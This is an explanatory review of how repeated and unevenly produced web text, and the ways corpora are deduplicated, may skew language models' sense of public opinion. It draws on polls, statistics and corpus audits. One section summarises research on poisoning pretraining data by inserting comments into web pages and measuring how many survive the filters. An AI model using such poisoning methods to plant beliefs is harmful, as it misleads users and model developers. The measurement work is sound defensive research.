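# Duplicated opinion text and language models' sense of public consensus

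## How repeated text could change what a model thinks people believe

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, called a corpus, most of which comes from the web. Some opinions appear on the web far more often than the number of people who hold them would suggest, because a few users write most of the posts, spammers repeat the same message, and news sites reprint each other's articles. People now ask language models what the public thinks, and researchers have begun to use them in place of survey respondents. So it matters whether a model's answers reflect how many people hold an opinion or only how many texts express it.

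A case from Virginia shows how much opinion on social media can differ from opinion in polls. In early 2019, a photograph surfaced from then-Governor Ralph Northam's 1984 medical school yearbook page, showing one person in blackface and another in a Ku Klux Klan costume. Condemnation on social media was universal, as Zhao, Yang and Bernstein recount in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), and major politicians demanded that Northam resign. But according to WTOP's *Virginians split over whether Northam should resign, poll shows* (2019), 47% of Virginians wanted him to resign and 47% did not, while Black respondents favored keeping him by 58% to 37%. A later survey of 636 residents, described in the University of Virginia's *Poll*, found 31% for resignation and 43% against. Zhao and colleagues write that most Virginians preferred Northam to stay. That slightly overstates the polls, which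 found an even split and a plurality, but the posts gave no sign of either result.

A model that learned about the affair from that month's posts might be asked whether the governor should resign and what share of Virginians think so. The posts point to "yes" and "nearly all of them" as the answers, but only the second is a factual error.

### What training rewards

Developers first train a base model to predict text. They feed it a passage, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and very large when it is close to 0.

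That penalty has a definite best answer. Suppose that in the corpus the words "I think this policy is" lead to "bad" 80 times in 100 and to "good" the other 20. A model that gives "bad" the probability q pays on average

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.8, where it comes to 0.50. Suppose also that only 40% of people think the policy bad. A model that answered q = 0.4 for that reason would pay 0.84, and training would push it away from the fact about people and toward the fact about text.

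Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that, in general, minimizing the penalty is the same as minimizing the distance between the model's probabilities and the distribution of the data, so the probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the training data. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model only approximates the distribution it learns from, and that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data.

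This concerns strings of words, but the same opinion can be worded in many ways. "Bad", "a disaster" and "I'd scrap it" all count as opposition. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that the matching carries over to meanings. They sample many answers from a model, group the ones that mean the same thing, and treat the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Among questions where a base model is 70% confident in this sense, it should be right about 70% of the time. If it were right only 60% of the time, slightly lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer would reduce the training penalty, and they argue that training would already have made such a simple correction. Base models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, did behave this way when they answered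 briefly. However, the proof covers only part of the argument, and the tests used questions with correct answers, such as trivia. Applying the result to opinions is an extrapolation, though a natural one, since the penalty is the same whatever the text is about.

In post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant, developers collect judgments of the model's replies and raise the probability of those that score well, regardless of how common they were in the corpus. They do this by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Xie and colleagues argue that under reinforcement learning even a slight edge in reward compounds with each update until the favored reply is nearly certain. They tested this on one small model, Qwen3-4B. More training on example answers cut its calibration error, the average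 gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization on the same material made its confidence less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning breaks the calibration of base models.

Opinions show the same sharpening. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put survey questions to nine models of the time. They found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave answers approving of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. Polls did not show such high approval, and it is unlikely that 99% of web text about Biden approves of him. The study also found that models trained only on internet text gave answers closer to the views of less educated, poorer or more conservative people, while models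 trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of richer, better educated and more liberal people. According to *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, a text predictor would be expected to reflect popular opinion, but the annotators who grade replies, and the companies that hire them, leave their own views in the model. So a lopsided answer from an assistant is weak evidence about its corpus, because post-training alone could have produced it.

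### A model's own answer and its estimate of other people's

The two questions about Northam require different measurements, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. A model's own-answer distribution is the set of percentages it produces across the answer options when someone asks it a question as if it were a respondent. Santurkar and colleagues measured this by giving the model a multiple-choice question from a Pew Research Center survey and recording the probability it gave to each answer letter as the next token. They then excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to total 100%. One can also ask the question many times and count the replies. A model's estimate of public opinion is the figure it gives when someone asks how many people hold a view.

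A person's own opinion can differ from their estimate of public opinion without contradiction. Someone may want the governor gone and know that half the state disagrees. In models the difference is large. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) took questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked three models to answer each question as a typical member of a country's public, and also to write out the percentages they would expect for that public. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. Without the instruction to play a member of a group, the disagreement was about as common.

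The models' written percentages were closer to the real survey results than their answer probabilities were, mostly because they spread answers across the options more as people did. Entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread, averaged 0.766 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the written percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer probabilities, which put nearly all the weight on one or two options. The two methods were about equally accurate at identifying the most popular option. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier named this the knowledge-to-simulation gap, and reported that answer probabilities matched human opinion worse than an even spread of answers did. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the gap again on nine tasks from behavioral science, except in a group of models specialized in human behavior. One of those models ranked second when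 it acted out the answers and last when it stated the percentages.

A model's stated percentages can be close to a survey's results partly by luck, so a close match doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the people surveyed. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolia was the second-closest match for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct among the 66 publics, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, and so are the model's percentages.

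A study of repeated text that measures only a model's own opinions may show that the model has come to favor one side, but it cannot show that the model misjudges what the public believes.

### Counting texts and counting people

On the side of the data there are also two quantities. The corpus share of an opinion is the fraction of texts on a question that express it. The population share is the fraction of people who hold it, as a sound survey would measure it. Let n_i be the number of texts that person i writes on the question, and let o_i be 1 if that person holds the opinion and 0 otherwise. Then, in a population of N people,

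corpus share = Σ n_i o_i / Σ n_i

population share = Σ o_i / N.

The population share gives everyone the same weight, including people who write nothing. The corpus share weights each person by n_i, the number of texts they write. The corpus share minus the population share equals the covariance of n_i and o_i divided by the average of n_i. The corpus therefore misstates opinion exactly when people on one side write more texts on average than people on the other, counting those who write nothing as zero.

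In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 600 support a policy and 400 oppose it. A tenth of each side writes about it online, which makes 60 supporters and 40 opponents. All the supporters and 36 of the opponents write one post each. The other four opponents, a vocal minority, write 50 posts each, every one worded differently.

| What one counts | Opposing | Total | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
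| Everyone | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Posts | 236 | 296 | 80% |
| Posts, after a spammer copies one opposing post 100 times | 336 | 396 | 85% |
| Posts, after exact deduplication | 236 | 296 | 80% |
| Authors | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Authors, if opponents were twice as likely to write | 80 | 140 | 57% |

Before the spammer adds any copies, four people in a thousand have written 200 of the 296 posts, which makes opponents look like an 80% majority when they are a 40% minority. The spammer's 100 copies add only five more points. Exact deduplication, which removes texts identical to another, removes those five points but leaves the four prolific writers' posts, since no two are the same. Counting each author once restores the 40% figure, but only because the example assumes that both sides were equally likely to write. If opponents were sufficiently more likely to write, they would be a majority of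 authors too, and the posts would not reveal the error because they contain nothing from the people who stayed silent.

Posting on real platforms is almost as skewed as in the example. According to Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, the most active quarter of adult American users produced 97% of that group's tweets in the summer of 2021. The median user in the other three quarters posted no tweets in a month. Retweets, which copy existing tweets, made up 49% of the active quarter's posts.

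Unequal output matters more if it is related to opinion, and Zhao and colleagues have evidence that it is. On r/politics, a large Reddit forum for American political news, 74.4% of the shared content had a liberal leaning, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. The comparison is rough because the first figure is based on the leanings of the news outlets that members linked to. They then surveyed members of twelve political forums and collected 439 responses. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. This creates a feedback loop in which an opinion that looks rare gets fewer posts and then looks even rarer.

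Partisan feeling also affects who posts. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) reports that moderate users post least and that the link between hostility to the other party and posting grew stronger over those years, even as fewer people took part. On Twitter, now X, the most active group was strongly partisan Democrats in 2020 and strongly partisan Republicans in 2024. If this is right, whether a corpus overrepresents Democratic or Republican views could depend on the year in which someone collected it.

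### How many voices 296 posts are worth

Survey statisticians have a standard way to express what unequal weights cost, which they owe to Leslie Kish. Applied to the posts, the effective number of equal voices is

(Σ n_i)² / Σ n_i².

In the example, 96 people post once and four post 50 times each, so the effective sample size is 296² / (96 + 4 × 2,500) = 87,616 / 10,096, or about 8.7. An average of the 296 posts is about as precise as an average from nine people who each posted once.

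The effective number measures precision and gives no information about bias. If the four prolific writers, who wrote 200 posts in total, were supporters instead of opponents, opposition would drop from 80% of the corpus to 14%. The effective number would still be 8.7, because its formula doesn't include o_i.

There is a version that does include bias. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, review work by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who starts from the correlation ρ between being in a sample and holding the opinion. If the sample contains a fraction f of the population, it is about as accurate as a random sample of size

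f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

In the last row of the table, 140 of the 1,000 people write and each counts once. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 140 because all the weights are equal. But opponents are more likely to write, the correlation between writing and opinion is 0.14, and Meng's formula gives an effective sample size of about 8. Counting each author once makes the weights equal, but the result is still no better than asking eight people at random.

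The penalty is very large at the scale of a country. In an example from Kawano and colleagues, a sample of 3 million out of 300 million people with a correlation of just 0.005 is worth about 400 random respondents. Meng describes this effect as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents very large surveys that overstated how many Americans had been vaccinated. It also notes that in February 2013 Google Trends predicted more than twice the official number of flu-like illnesses. Those surveys at least set out to ask people, whereas a web crawl makes no attempt at a fair sample, and collecting more pages would not make it one.

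### Why a model might escape the error

A model does more than tally posts, because training matches its probabilities to the frequencies of text in a given context. The relevant passages for "I think the governor should" are people's opinions, while those for "A new poll finds that the share of Virginians who want the governor to resign is" are news reports about polls. WTOP's story and the University of Virginia's figures are both on the web, so a model could learn to continue the first phrase with the prevailing opinion on social media and the second with 47%. Training would reward both continuations, since its objective does not require estimates of public opinion to follow the opinion's share of the corpus.

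However, polls cover only a small part of what people have opinions about. There may be plenty of posts about a zoning dispute or a new phone but no survey. The closest thing to a poll result would then be a remark like "everybody hates this", often written by someone who shares that opinion.

Clues about who is writing might also help a model recognize when many posts come from one person. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. The 10,000 articles weren't labeled by author type, but a simple readout of the network's internal state after five statements identified the type with 98% accuracy. A model with that ability could in principle detect that 50 posts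 share a style and a set of grievances, and treat them as the work of one person.

To correct for repeated text, a model would have to recognize authors and then count each of them once. It would have no particular reason to take the second step, because next-token prediction doesn't require it. When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% fit the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third, close to the equal shares of articles in the training text. If one kind of author had written ten times as many articles, a network trained to predict them would have been right to reproduce that imbalance.

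Models may also learn to discount poor sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) contrast a Wikipedia article, whose content helps predict much other text, with a post on the message board 4chan, whose content helps less. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up names and their definitions. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the rest of the data, and another marked definitions that did not. In a second round of training on new definitions, the model learned more from those with the tag that had marked consistent definitions. The difference was small, though it grew with model size.

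Learning to favor reliable sources could protect a model from the effect of repeated text, but it could also backfire. In the experiment, "reliable" meant consistent with other text in the training data. A slogan that appears on 10,000 pages is highly consistent with its own copies, so a model that learned to favor sources that are reliable in this sense might favor the spam. Research on text in the prompt, which involves no training, gives some grounds for worry. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models prefer government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media, until someone repeats the less credible source.

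Finally, corpora include writing about how a small group can produce much of the text, such as complaints about vocal minorities, exposés of bot networks, and the Pew finding that a quarter of users write nearly everything. A model that has learned these facts could apply them when someone asks it to estimate public opinion. But it may not do so without a reminder, and it could not infer from the general facts alone which side of a given dispute is overrepresented.

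### The rival predictions

Three accounts differ on what would happen if someone added the 100 copies to the example corpus and trained the model again.

If models simply absorb how often opinions appear in their training text, duplicates should move both a base model's own answers and its estimate of public opinion from around 80% opposition to the policy toward 85%. Exact deduplication would bring both back to around 80%, but the estimate would still be twice the true share of people who oppose the policy.

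If models learn what the public believes from text other than the opinions themselves, repeated copies would still shift the models' own answers, but their estimates of public opinion would stay near 40% wherever the corpus includes a decent poll. On questions that no pollster has asked, the estimates would move back toward the corpus share. This account is testable because it predicts good estimates on famous questions and bad ones on obscure questions with the same amount of repetition.

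If post-training determines the assistant's answers, the copies might shift the base model but barely affect the assistant built on it. The assistant's own answers would be close to 0% or 100%, depending on the graders' preferences. This explanation applies mostly to those answers. Even if the assistant's answer on whether the policy is good were fixed, its estimate of how many people like the policy could still be wrong because of the corpus.

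The accounts can all be partly true, and their relative importance can vary by model and question. Telling them apart requires questions on which the corpus and the public disagree, as they did over Northam. Where web text and polls agree, a model that matches the polls may only be reflecting how many posts express each view. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) attempts such a test by comparing models' leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those of the training corpora and with surveyed opinion.

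## How much repetition survives in training corpora

The spammer's 100 copies in the example could affect a model only if they were still in the corpus when training began. Most developers first deduplicate the corpus, removing exact duplicates or near-duplicates. They do this to save computing time and to keep models from reproducing their training text, not to balance the opinions in the corpus. How much repetition remains depends on what counts as a copy and how many copies the developers keep.

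### How deduplication works

The simplest way to remove duplicates is to look for identical documents. A program puts each document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number, and keeps one document for each number. Identical texts always produce the same number, so the program finds every exact duplicate among the documents it compares. But adding one comma changes the number, so the program keeps the altered copy as a new text.

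Finding copied passages inside otherwise different documents requires another method. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined all the documents of a corpus into one long string and sorted its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is the text from any position to the end, so the sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The repeated "ana" is easy to spot because the two suffixes that begin with it are now neighbors. A paragraph repeated among billions of words also appears at the start of neighboring suffixes, so a program only has to compare each suffix with the next one. Lee and colleagues treated any shared run of 50 tokens or more as a duplicate and removed it from one of the documents.

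Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. Take three posts about a parking fee:

1. The new parking fee will kill small shops downtown.
2. The new parking fee will kill small shops here.
3. Charging for parking is going to drive customers away from local stores.

Posts 1 and 2 each contain seven overlapping three-word sequences. They share six of the eight distinct sequences between them, so their similarity, known as the Jaccard index, is 6/8 = 0.75. Post 3 makes the same complaint but shares no sequence with the others, so its similarity to them is 0.

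Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each word sequence an effectively random number, and the program records only the smallest number for each document. Across posts 1 and 2, the smallest number is equally likely to belong to any of the eight sequences, and both posts get that number if it belongs to one of the six they share. The chance that two documents get the same number therefore equals their Jaccard index. With 128 different hash functions, a common choice, posts 1 and 2 would have about 96 numbers in common.

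To avoid comparing even these short lists pair by pair, the program divides them into groups and flags two documents if they agree on every number in at least one group. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, gives its settings as 14 groups of eight numbers, based on sequences of five words. With those settings, the probability of flagging a pair with similarity s is

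1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which is about 77% when s is 0.75 and only 5% when s is 0.5.

### What the first audits found

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents, and to RealNews, a corpus of 31 million news articles. Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% in RealNews. Repeated passages of at least 50 tokens accounted for 7.18% of the text in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews. The creators of both corpora had already tried to remove duplicates. They had hashed whole paragraphs in C4 and the first 100 characters of each article in RealNews, which is a weak test when several news sites run the same story with slightly different openings.

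The averages don't show how unevenly the copies are spread. Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 were just pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. A single 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. So a corpus with a duplication rate of 3% can still contain some statements tens of thousands of times. In C4, however, the near-duplicates were often computer-generated pages that reveal little about public opinion, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates.

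The rate also depends heavily on the method. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus in 59 natural and programming languages. Exact duplicates had already been removed from its web-crawled part when a comparison of whole documents there marked about 0.7% of them as near-duplicates. A search for long shared passages in documents of more than 6,000 characters found that 21.67% of the data was duplicated.

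Some of the repetition in older corpora was intentional. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 139 million documents in the Pile, a popular open corpus, had at least one exact duplicate. These documents contained 64.6 million distinct texts, with about two copies of each, because the Pile's creators had included some sources more than once.

### What recent corpora keep

Most web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of the web. A page that stays online appears in successive snapshots. Much of the duplication therefore comes from repeated crawling rather than from people repeating text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 snapshots. Its developers removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, so an unchanged page could appear up to 96 times.

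Later users of that corpus have measured how many copies this leaves. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran MinHash across all of FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational value, which reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. A cybersecurity subset described in *Primus* (2025) fell from 1.21 billion to 0.23 billion. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of English-language state media articles fell from 79 million to 21 million when the researchers kept only one copy per web address. These reductions imply an average of roughly four to six copies per text. Such repetition gives pages that stay online unchanged for years, such as a newspaper's archived editorials, more weight than forum threads that people edit or delete.

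Developers accept these copies because removing them doesn't reliably produce better models. FineWeb's developers got better results from deduplicating each snapshot separately than from deduplicating everything at once. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, its average score on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 51.89 to 51.51. But on the cybersecurity subset, the deduplicated text was clearly better.

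An experiment by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, helps explain the mixed results. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, chosen in different ways from DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus. Models trained on one copy of each text that had at least seven copies scored an average of 45.8 on 22 tasks. The average was 41.7 when they removed all duplicates and then chose texts at random, and 34.1 when they chose whole clusters, copies included. Texts that people copy often seem to be better training material than average, but training on all the copies seems to be harmful.

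This finding is awkward in the case of public opinion because it gives developers a reason to treat copying as a sign of quality. Several developers now remove duplicates across the whole corpus and then deliberately put some repetition back.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the most thorough deduplication. Its web corpus, part of the Dolma 3 collection, had 38.7 billion documents before deduplication. Exact matching cut it to 12.8 billion and near-duplicate matching to 9.8 billion. A search for shared passages of 500 bytes or more then removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents. After that, the developers scored every document for quality and repeated the best ones. In their example, they discard the worst 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times.

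For *K2-V2* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model, the LLM360 project repeated documents according to how many copies had originally occurred. It included a document three times if there had been two to five copies, five times for six to 100, eight times for 101 to 1,000, and ten times for more than 1,000. Adding up the published shares shows that about 65% of the web text in the training mix comes from documents that had duplicates. The most-copied documents, mainly disclaimers and terms of service, got the highest weight but made up less than 0.01% of the mix.

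*FineWeb2* objects to this scheme, arguing that the most-copied documents are generally of low quality. It instead sets the number of copies by how often quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. Documents from the cluster sizes with the lowest rejection rates got up to ten copies, and those from sizes with above-average rejection rates got one. In French, rejection rates were high for both uncopied pages and the most-copied 0.1%. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, reports weights that rise with the number of duplicates but are capped for very large clusters, which tend to be spam. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes counting how many snapshots and how many different websites a document appears in, and using the counts as one of several quality signals.

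The spammer in the example ends up with 101 identical posts, counting the original. If the post passed the quality filters, the different rules would leave very different numbers of them:

| Rule from | Copies left of 101 |
|---|---|
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | 1 per snapshot |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 to 7, depending on topic and quality score |
| *K2-V2* | 8 |
| *FineWeb2* | 1 to 10, depending on how the filters treat clusters of that size |

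Even with eight copies, opponents of the policy would have 243 of 303 posts, or 80%, the same share as before the spammer arrived. Current methods therefore mostly solve the problem of mass copying of whole documents, but there are exceptions. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that DCLM, whose developers had searched for duplicates only within separate portions of the corpus, still contained a cluster of nearly a million documents that looked like advertisements.

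Weighting by quality could change the balance of opinion much more than the spammer did. Suppose that 30 of the 60 posts supporting the policy scored in the top 5% and appeared seven times, while every other post appeared once. Supporters would then have 240 texts and opponents 236, so the opponents' 80% majority would become a nearly even split. Dolma 3's developers trained its quality classifier to prefer text that resembles chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of long explanations from Reddit. People who write like that would get more weight, and so would any opinions they are more likely to hold.

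### What deduplication misses

A corpus without duplicate documents can still contain many duplicate sentences. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from a corpus, split the rest into lines, and treated lines that differed only in their numbers as the same. Lines that occurred once made up just 54.2% of the text. Lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% and were mostly menus, license notices and advertisements. Lines that occurred only a few times were more varied and included quotations, reposted passages and ordinary paragraphs.

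Their method for thinning out such lines has an odd effect on repeated claims. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times, with L below 512, the number of copies to keep is

1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512),

rounded up, and never less than one. A 100-character sentence that occurs 33 times keeps 11 copies, but the same sentence occurring 1,000 times keeps only one. A moderately popular talking point can thus end up with more weight than one that people repeat everywhere. The method also leaves repeated stretches of under 100 characters in place, so as not to chop documents into fragments. A short slogan in the middle of otherwise original posts would survive in all of them.

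Form letters with changed details can also get through deduplication. A 100-word letter contains 96 sequences of five words, and changing a word in the middle alters five of them. If two versions differ in three places spread through the letter, they share 81 of 111 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.73, and the FineWeb2 settings would flag the pair about 69% of the time. With six differences, the similarity is 0.52 and the chance is 8%. Deduplication would catch more of the letters in a large campaign, because each letter has to match only one of the many other versions to join a cluster.

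Any method that compares words will miss paraphrases, like post 3 about the parking fee. Some developers have begun to compare meanings as well. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), MinHash reduced a collection of 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion, and semantic deduplication, which looks for documents with much the same meaning, then removed 19.4% of the remainder.

Merging texts that have the same meaning could catch a press release that 50 websites have reworded, but it could also remove evidence of real agreement. If 200 people independently write that the parking fee will hurt local shops, merging their texts would make a common opinion look rare. Exact deduplication has the same flaw to a lesser degree, since it would keep only one copy of a petition that 10,000 people posted under their own names. A corpus with a single text for each distinct opinion would show a 50–50 split on every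 yes-or-no question. Past some point, therefore, removing more duplicates moves an opinion's share of the corpus further from its share of the population.

None of these methods would catch the posts by the four prolific opponents in the example. Counting authors would, but developers often discard the information this requires. The *xGen-small Technical Report* lists web address, crawl time, language and hash as the details kept with each document. The developers of K2-V2 replaced usernames in chat logs with generic placeholders, and Laurençon and colleagues blanked out social media handles. Both changes are sensible ways to protect privacy, but they make it harder to discover that one person wrote 50 of the posts.

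### How many user comments get through

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) give the best measurements of how much user-written text reaches a corpus, and they also train models on such text. They sampled 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and looked for signs of a comment system. In saved copies of the pages that had one, they replaced existing comments with test text averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through software that extracts their plain text and through filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline.

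| Stage | Share remaining from the previous stage |
|---|---|
| Sampled pages with comments | 3.4% |
| Inserted comments still present after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Pages that passed the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Pages that passed the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Pages that passed the quality filter | 47.1% |

Together, the three filters let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Multiplying the pass rates of all the stages implies that about 0.13% of the sampled pages get through. The filters let through 7.2% of pages with their original comments, which suggests that the test text was not unusually likely to pass.

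Adding document-level deduplication did not change these figures, probably because a comment is a small part of its page. The average web document in the K2-V2 corpus has 544 words. If the same 37-word comment appeared under two different articles of that length, the two pages would share only about 3% of their word sequences, far too little for MinHash to match them. The filters also operate on whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mainly on the article above it.

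Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering removes most of them, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after deduplication and the first filters. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, comments would appear in about 2.4% of the finished web documents (3.4% × 71.9%). This rough estimate suggests that the 0.13% figure understates how common comments are in the text that models learn from.

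The audit covers one pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl different pages or filter them differently. Fang and colleagues complain that these companies reveal little about how they filter their data.

### Posts from platforms and text from machines

The few people who write most of the posts affect a model only if their posts reach its training corpus. By Kish's formula for effective sample size, the imbalance in posting that Pew found among American Twitter users means that 100 of them count as no more than 27 people who post equally often.

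The open corpora contain little text collected directly from social media platforms. The source lists for K2-V2 and for the main training stage of Olmo 3 include no separate collection of posts from X or Facebook. The K2-V2 mix does include Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but together they make up only about 0.5% of it. Many websites also block crawlers. The writing of the most active social media users therefore probably enters these corpora mainly through comment sections, forums that crawlers can read, and articles that quote their posts.

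*FineWeb2* barely contains ordinary people's opinions in many smaller languages. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model would have to learn what speakers of those languages think from scripture and encyclopedia articles, or from what people write about them in other languages.

Reddit text reaches Olmo 3 less directly. After the main training, its developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, 5.9% of which came from a dataset called Reddit to Flashcards. To make it, they chose forums on academic subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. The choice of forums probably kept out most political argument. Still, the format suits opinions poorly because it requires a correct answer, which comment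 threads often lack.

More than half of that later stage comes from datasets that the Olmo 3 developers label as synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them, though most of these datasets concern mathematics, code and reasoning. Synthetic text also makes up a large part of K2-V2's main training. Its developers took pages that they rated highly, had a small model write questions and answers about each one, and added these to the end of the page. The resulting documents make up 15.8% of the mix. The mix also includes the same pages without the questions and answers, so an opinion on one of them appears in both versions and perhaps again in the answers.

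Much less is known about machine-written text that was already on the web. Lee and colleagues noticed that most of the duplicates in their Wikipedia corpus were automatically generated pages, such as sports results. Laurençon and colleagues tried to exclude pages that machines had produced to attract search engines, partly by rejecting documents with too few common words such as "the" and "of". This filter catches lists of keywords, but today's models write fluent sentences that would easily pass it.

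Rewriting by a model can also hide repetition. Graf and colleagues tested whether inserted claims survived such rewriting, and about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs kept their meaning. Each rewritten version has new wording, so a search for near-duplicates may not match it to the original.

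## Whether model answers follow the corpus or the public

An audit can establish which opinions a corpus contains, but not whether a model trained on it gives the same ones. The easiest way to check is to measure the opinions in the corpus, the model's answers and public opinion on the same set of questions, and see which of the three correlate. Two studies have made this kind of comparison in detail for political opinions, but only one included the public.

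### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues' *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* starts with a survey by the political scientists Stephen Jessee, Neil Malhotra and Maya Sen. The survey covers 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 people chose between two positions, one of which matched the Court's ruling. In a case about worship during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, 53.6% agreed with the Court that states cannot prohibit in-person religious gatherings, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29.0% of Democrats.

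The researchers put the same questions to eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, and asked each one "What do you think?" They collected five answers to each of six versions of the prompt, so each model's own-answer distribution on a case is based on 30 replies.

To find a corpus's leaning on each case, the researchers searched it for documents using two topic keywords and the names of the parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, which concerned execution by lethal injection, the keywords were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case from Dolma, the predecessor of the Dolma 3 collection, leaving out very long ones. Meta's Llama-3-70B then scored each document's support for the ruling from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive) or marked it as unrelated. The average score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, became the corpus's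 position on the case. This isn't quite a corpus share, since 100 neutral documents get the same average as 50 in favor and 50 against.

The model's scores correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68. Two human annotators' scores correlated at 0.76 on a smaller sample, so the model agreed with a human annotator nearly as closely as a second human did.

The clearest results come from two versions of Olmo-7B, because Dolma is the exact corpus its developers trained it on. Across the 32 cases, the two versions' answers correlated with Dolma's leanings at 0.57 and 0.63. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures move in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 0.36 to 0.80. Dolma's leanings statistically account for only about 40% of the variation in that version's answers.

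Neither version's answers correlated significantly with surveyed public opinion, nor did those of most of the other models. But with 32 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest relationship with public opinion. Ten of the cases also rely on survey answers from 2010, at least a decade before the models were released.

A significant correlation with the corpus and a non-significant one with the public don't by themselves show that the first is larger. Xu and colleagues therefore used a test published by E. J. Williams in 1959, which compares two correlations that share a variable. Let r_mc be the correlation between model and corpus, r_mh the one between model and a human group, r_ch the one between corpus and human group, and n the number of cases. Then

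t = (r_mc − r_mh) √[(n − 1)(1 + r_ch)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r_mc + r_mh)²(1 − r_ch)³/4],

where K = 1 − r_mc² − r_mh² − r_ch² + 2 r_mc r_mh r_ch. With 32 cases, t has to be about 2 for the difference to be significant.

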